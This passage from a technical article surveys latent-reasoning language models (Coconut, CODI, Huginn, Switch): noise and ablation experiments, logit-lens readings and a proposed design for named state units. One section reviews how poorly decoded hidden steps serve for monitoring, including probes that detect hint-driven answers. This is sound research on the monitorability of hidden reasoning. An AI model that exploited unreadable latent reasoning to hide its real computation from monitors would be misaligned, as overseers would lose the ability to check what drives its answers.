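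Olszowiec and colleagues also added random noise to the state before the first loop. Some of the models, including Huginn, receive the prompt again at every loop, and noise 50 times as large as the state barely affected them. The others receive the prompt only once, and noise four times as large as the state made them produce broken or unrelated text. A hand-made correction to the state of a model like Huginn would probably fade too, because every loop brings back the original prompt. The user would have to repeat the correction at each loop, much as a doctor holds a grounded unit fixed.

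### Whether the answer depends on the hidden steps

Removing the hidden steps is a simple test of whether a model needs them. Aswal and colleagues did this for arithmetic and for puzzles that require following links through a graph. All the models started from GPT-2:

| Model | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, steps removed | Graph puzzles | Graph puzzles, steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7% | 7.7% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
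| Coconut with a different training schedule | 30.8% | 39.1% | 96.0% | 91.8% |
| CODI | 41.8% | 25.6% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Fixed vectors instead of feedback | 26.4% | 21.4% | 95.4% | 95.6% |

Coconut needs its hidden steps for arithmetic but hardly needs them for the graph puzzles. But with a different training schedule, it did better at arithmetic without them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe likewise found that Coconut and CODI rarely needed any hidden steps for logic puzzles, whereas models with written reasoning needed 47% to 98% of their text.

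Hidden vectors can also influence an answer that does not normally depend on them. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that removing every hidden vector changed only 10.7% of answers, while small edits designed to favour the correct answer changed 21.5% to 24.1%. Swapping in all the hidden vectors from a different problem changed 2.5% of answers, whereas swapping written reasoning in the same way changed 95.0%.

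The most striking intervention result comes from Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence*. Their 8-billion-parameter model, Switch, writes most of its reasoning as text but can produce a marker that starts a few hidden steps and another that ends them. They selected competition mathematics problems that the model had solved with the help of hidden steps, then ran them again with changes to the hidden vectors:

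| Hidden vectors | Problems still correct |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% |
| Replaced with zeros | 33.3% |
| Replaced with random vectors of the same length | 90.5% |
| Hidden steps skipped | 81.0% |

Replacing the vectors with zeros lowered the score by 66.7 points, while replacing them with random vectors lowered it by 9.5. Yang and colleagues conclude that the hidden steps perform a specific calculation that the answer depends on. The random-vector result is evidence against this, because if the answer depended on the vectors' particular contents, random contents should have done about as much damage as zeros. A vector of zeros is also unlike any input in the model's training, so it may disrupt the later text for reasons unrelated to the missing contents. The answers seem to depend much more on having a vector of normal size in that position than on the information in it, perhaps because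 the model can do the same calculation in the surrounding text.

The sample was probably small as well. Yang and colleagues do not give its size, but all the percentages fit 21 problems or a multiple of 21. With 21 problems, the random vectors would have changed two answers.

With the logit lens, the most likely word at every hidden step in Switch was the marker that ends the hidden steps. Related words such as "angle" and "inverse" ranked lower at the first step of a trigonometry problem. If random numbers can replace the vector without changing the answer, those words don't explain the answer. SIM-CoT's more fluent readings need the same check. In the watermelon problem, the first hidden step decodes to 36, and the model next takes away three quarters of the remaining 84 to get 21. If someone edits that first step so that it decodes to 40, the answer should change to 20. If the answer stays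 at 21, the decoded sentence at best describes something the model also works out elsewhere.

Decoded text also has limits as a monitoring tool. Ferreira and colleagues trained models to use hints that gave the correct answer, then tested which methods could detect that a hint had changed a model's answer. A probe on the hidden values at the answer was the most consistent method. Classifiers trained on the decoded hidden steps could match it on mathematics but not on common-sense questions. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) also attempts to make hidden steps readable, for questions about images. GPT-4o scored how well the decoded steps fitted the final answer, from 0 to 1, and the average was about 0.5 for correct answers and 0.26 for wrong ones. Even a high score would show only that two pieces of text agree, not that the hidden vectors produced the answer.

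### Reserving named units in a large recurrent model

A literature search found no large recurrent language model with individual state units reserved for named concepts, although one may exist under a different description. *ActivationReasoning* (2025) comes fairly close, but its language model has no reserved units. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses the language model's hidden vector as many features, only a few of which are active at once. People or programs assign concepts to these features after training, and logical rules then combine the concepts. Steerling-8B has named concepts, but it recalculates them at each position instead of carrying them forward.

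The semi-diagonal update does not fit inside a transformer, because the transformer's layers mix all the numbers in the hidden vector. A designer of such a model would therefore need to put the named units elsewhere. One untested option is a grounded cell between the recurrent steps. The cell would update each named unit from its own old value and the transformer's latest hidden vector, then feed the new values back as part of the next input.

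The size would be manageable. With a hidden vector of 2,048 numbers, each unit needs 3 × 2,049 weights for its two gates and its candidate. 33,000 concepts, about as many as Steerling-8B has labels for, would need roughly 203 million weights, plus 68 million to feed the values back. Direct connections between all the units would add another 3.3 billion.

Suitable labels would be harder to obtain. Steerling-8B's labels cover whole passages, but a belief needs labels at many points in each text for whether the text up to that point supports the concept. Training would also be slow, because each recurrent step can't start until the previous one finishes.

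Attention is the most serious obstacle because, after a doctor corrects a unit, the transformer can still attend to the original words and reach the same wrong conclusion without using the unit. The designer could prevent this by letting later steps access only the recurrent state, but the model would then lose the direct access to earlier text that gives transformers much of their advantage over a GRU.
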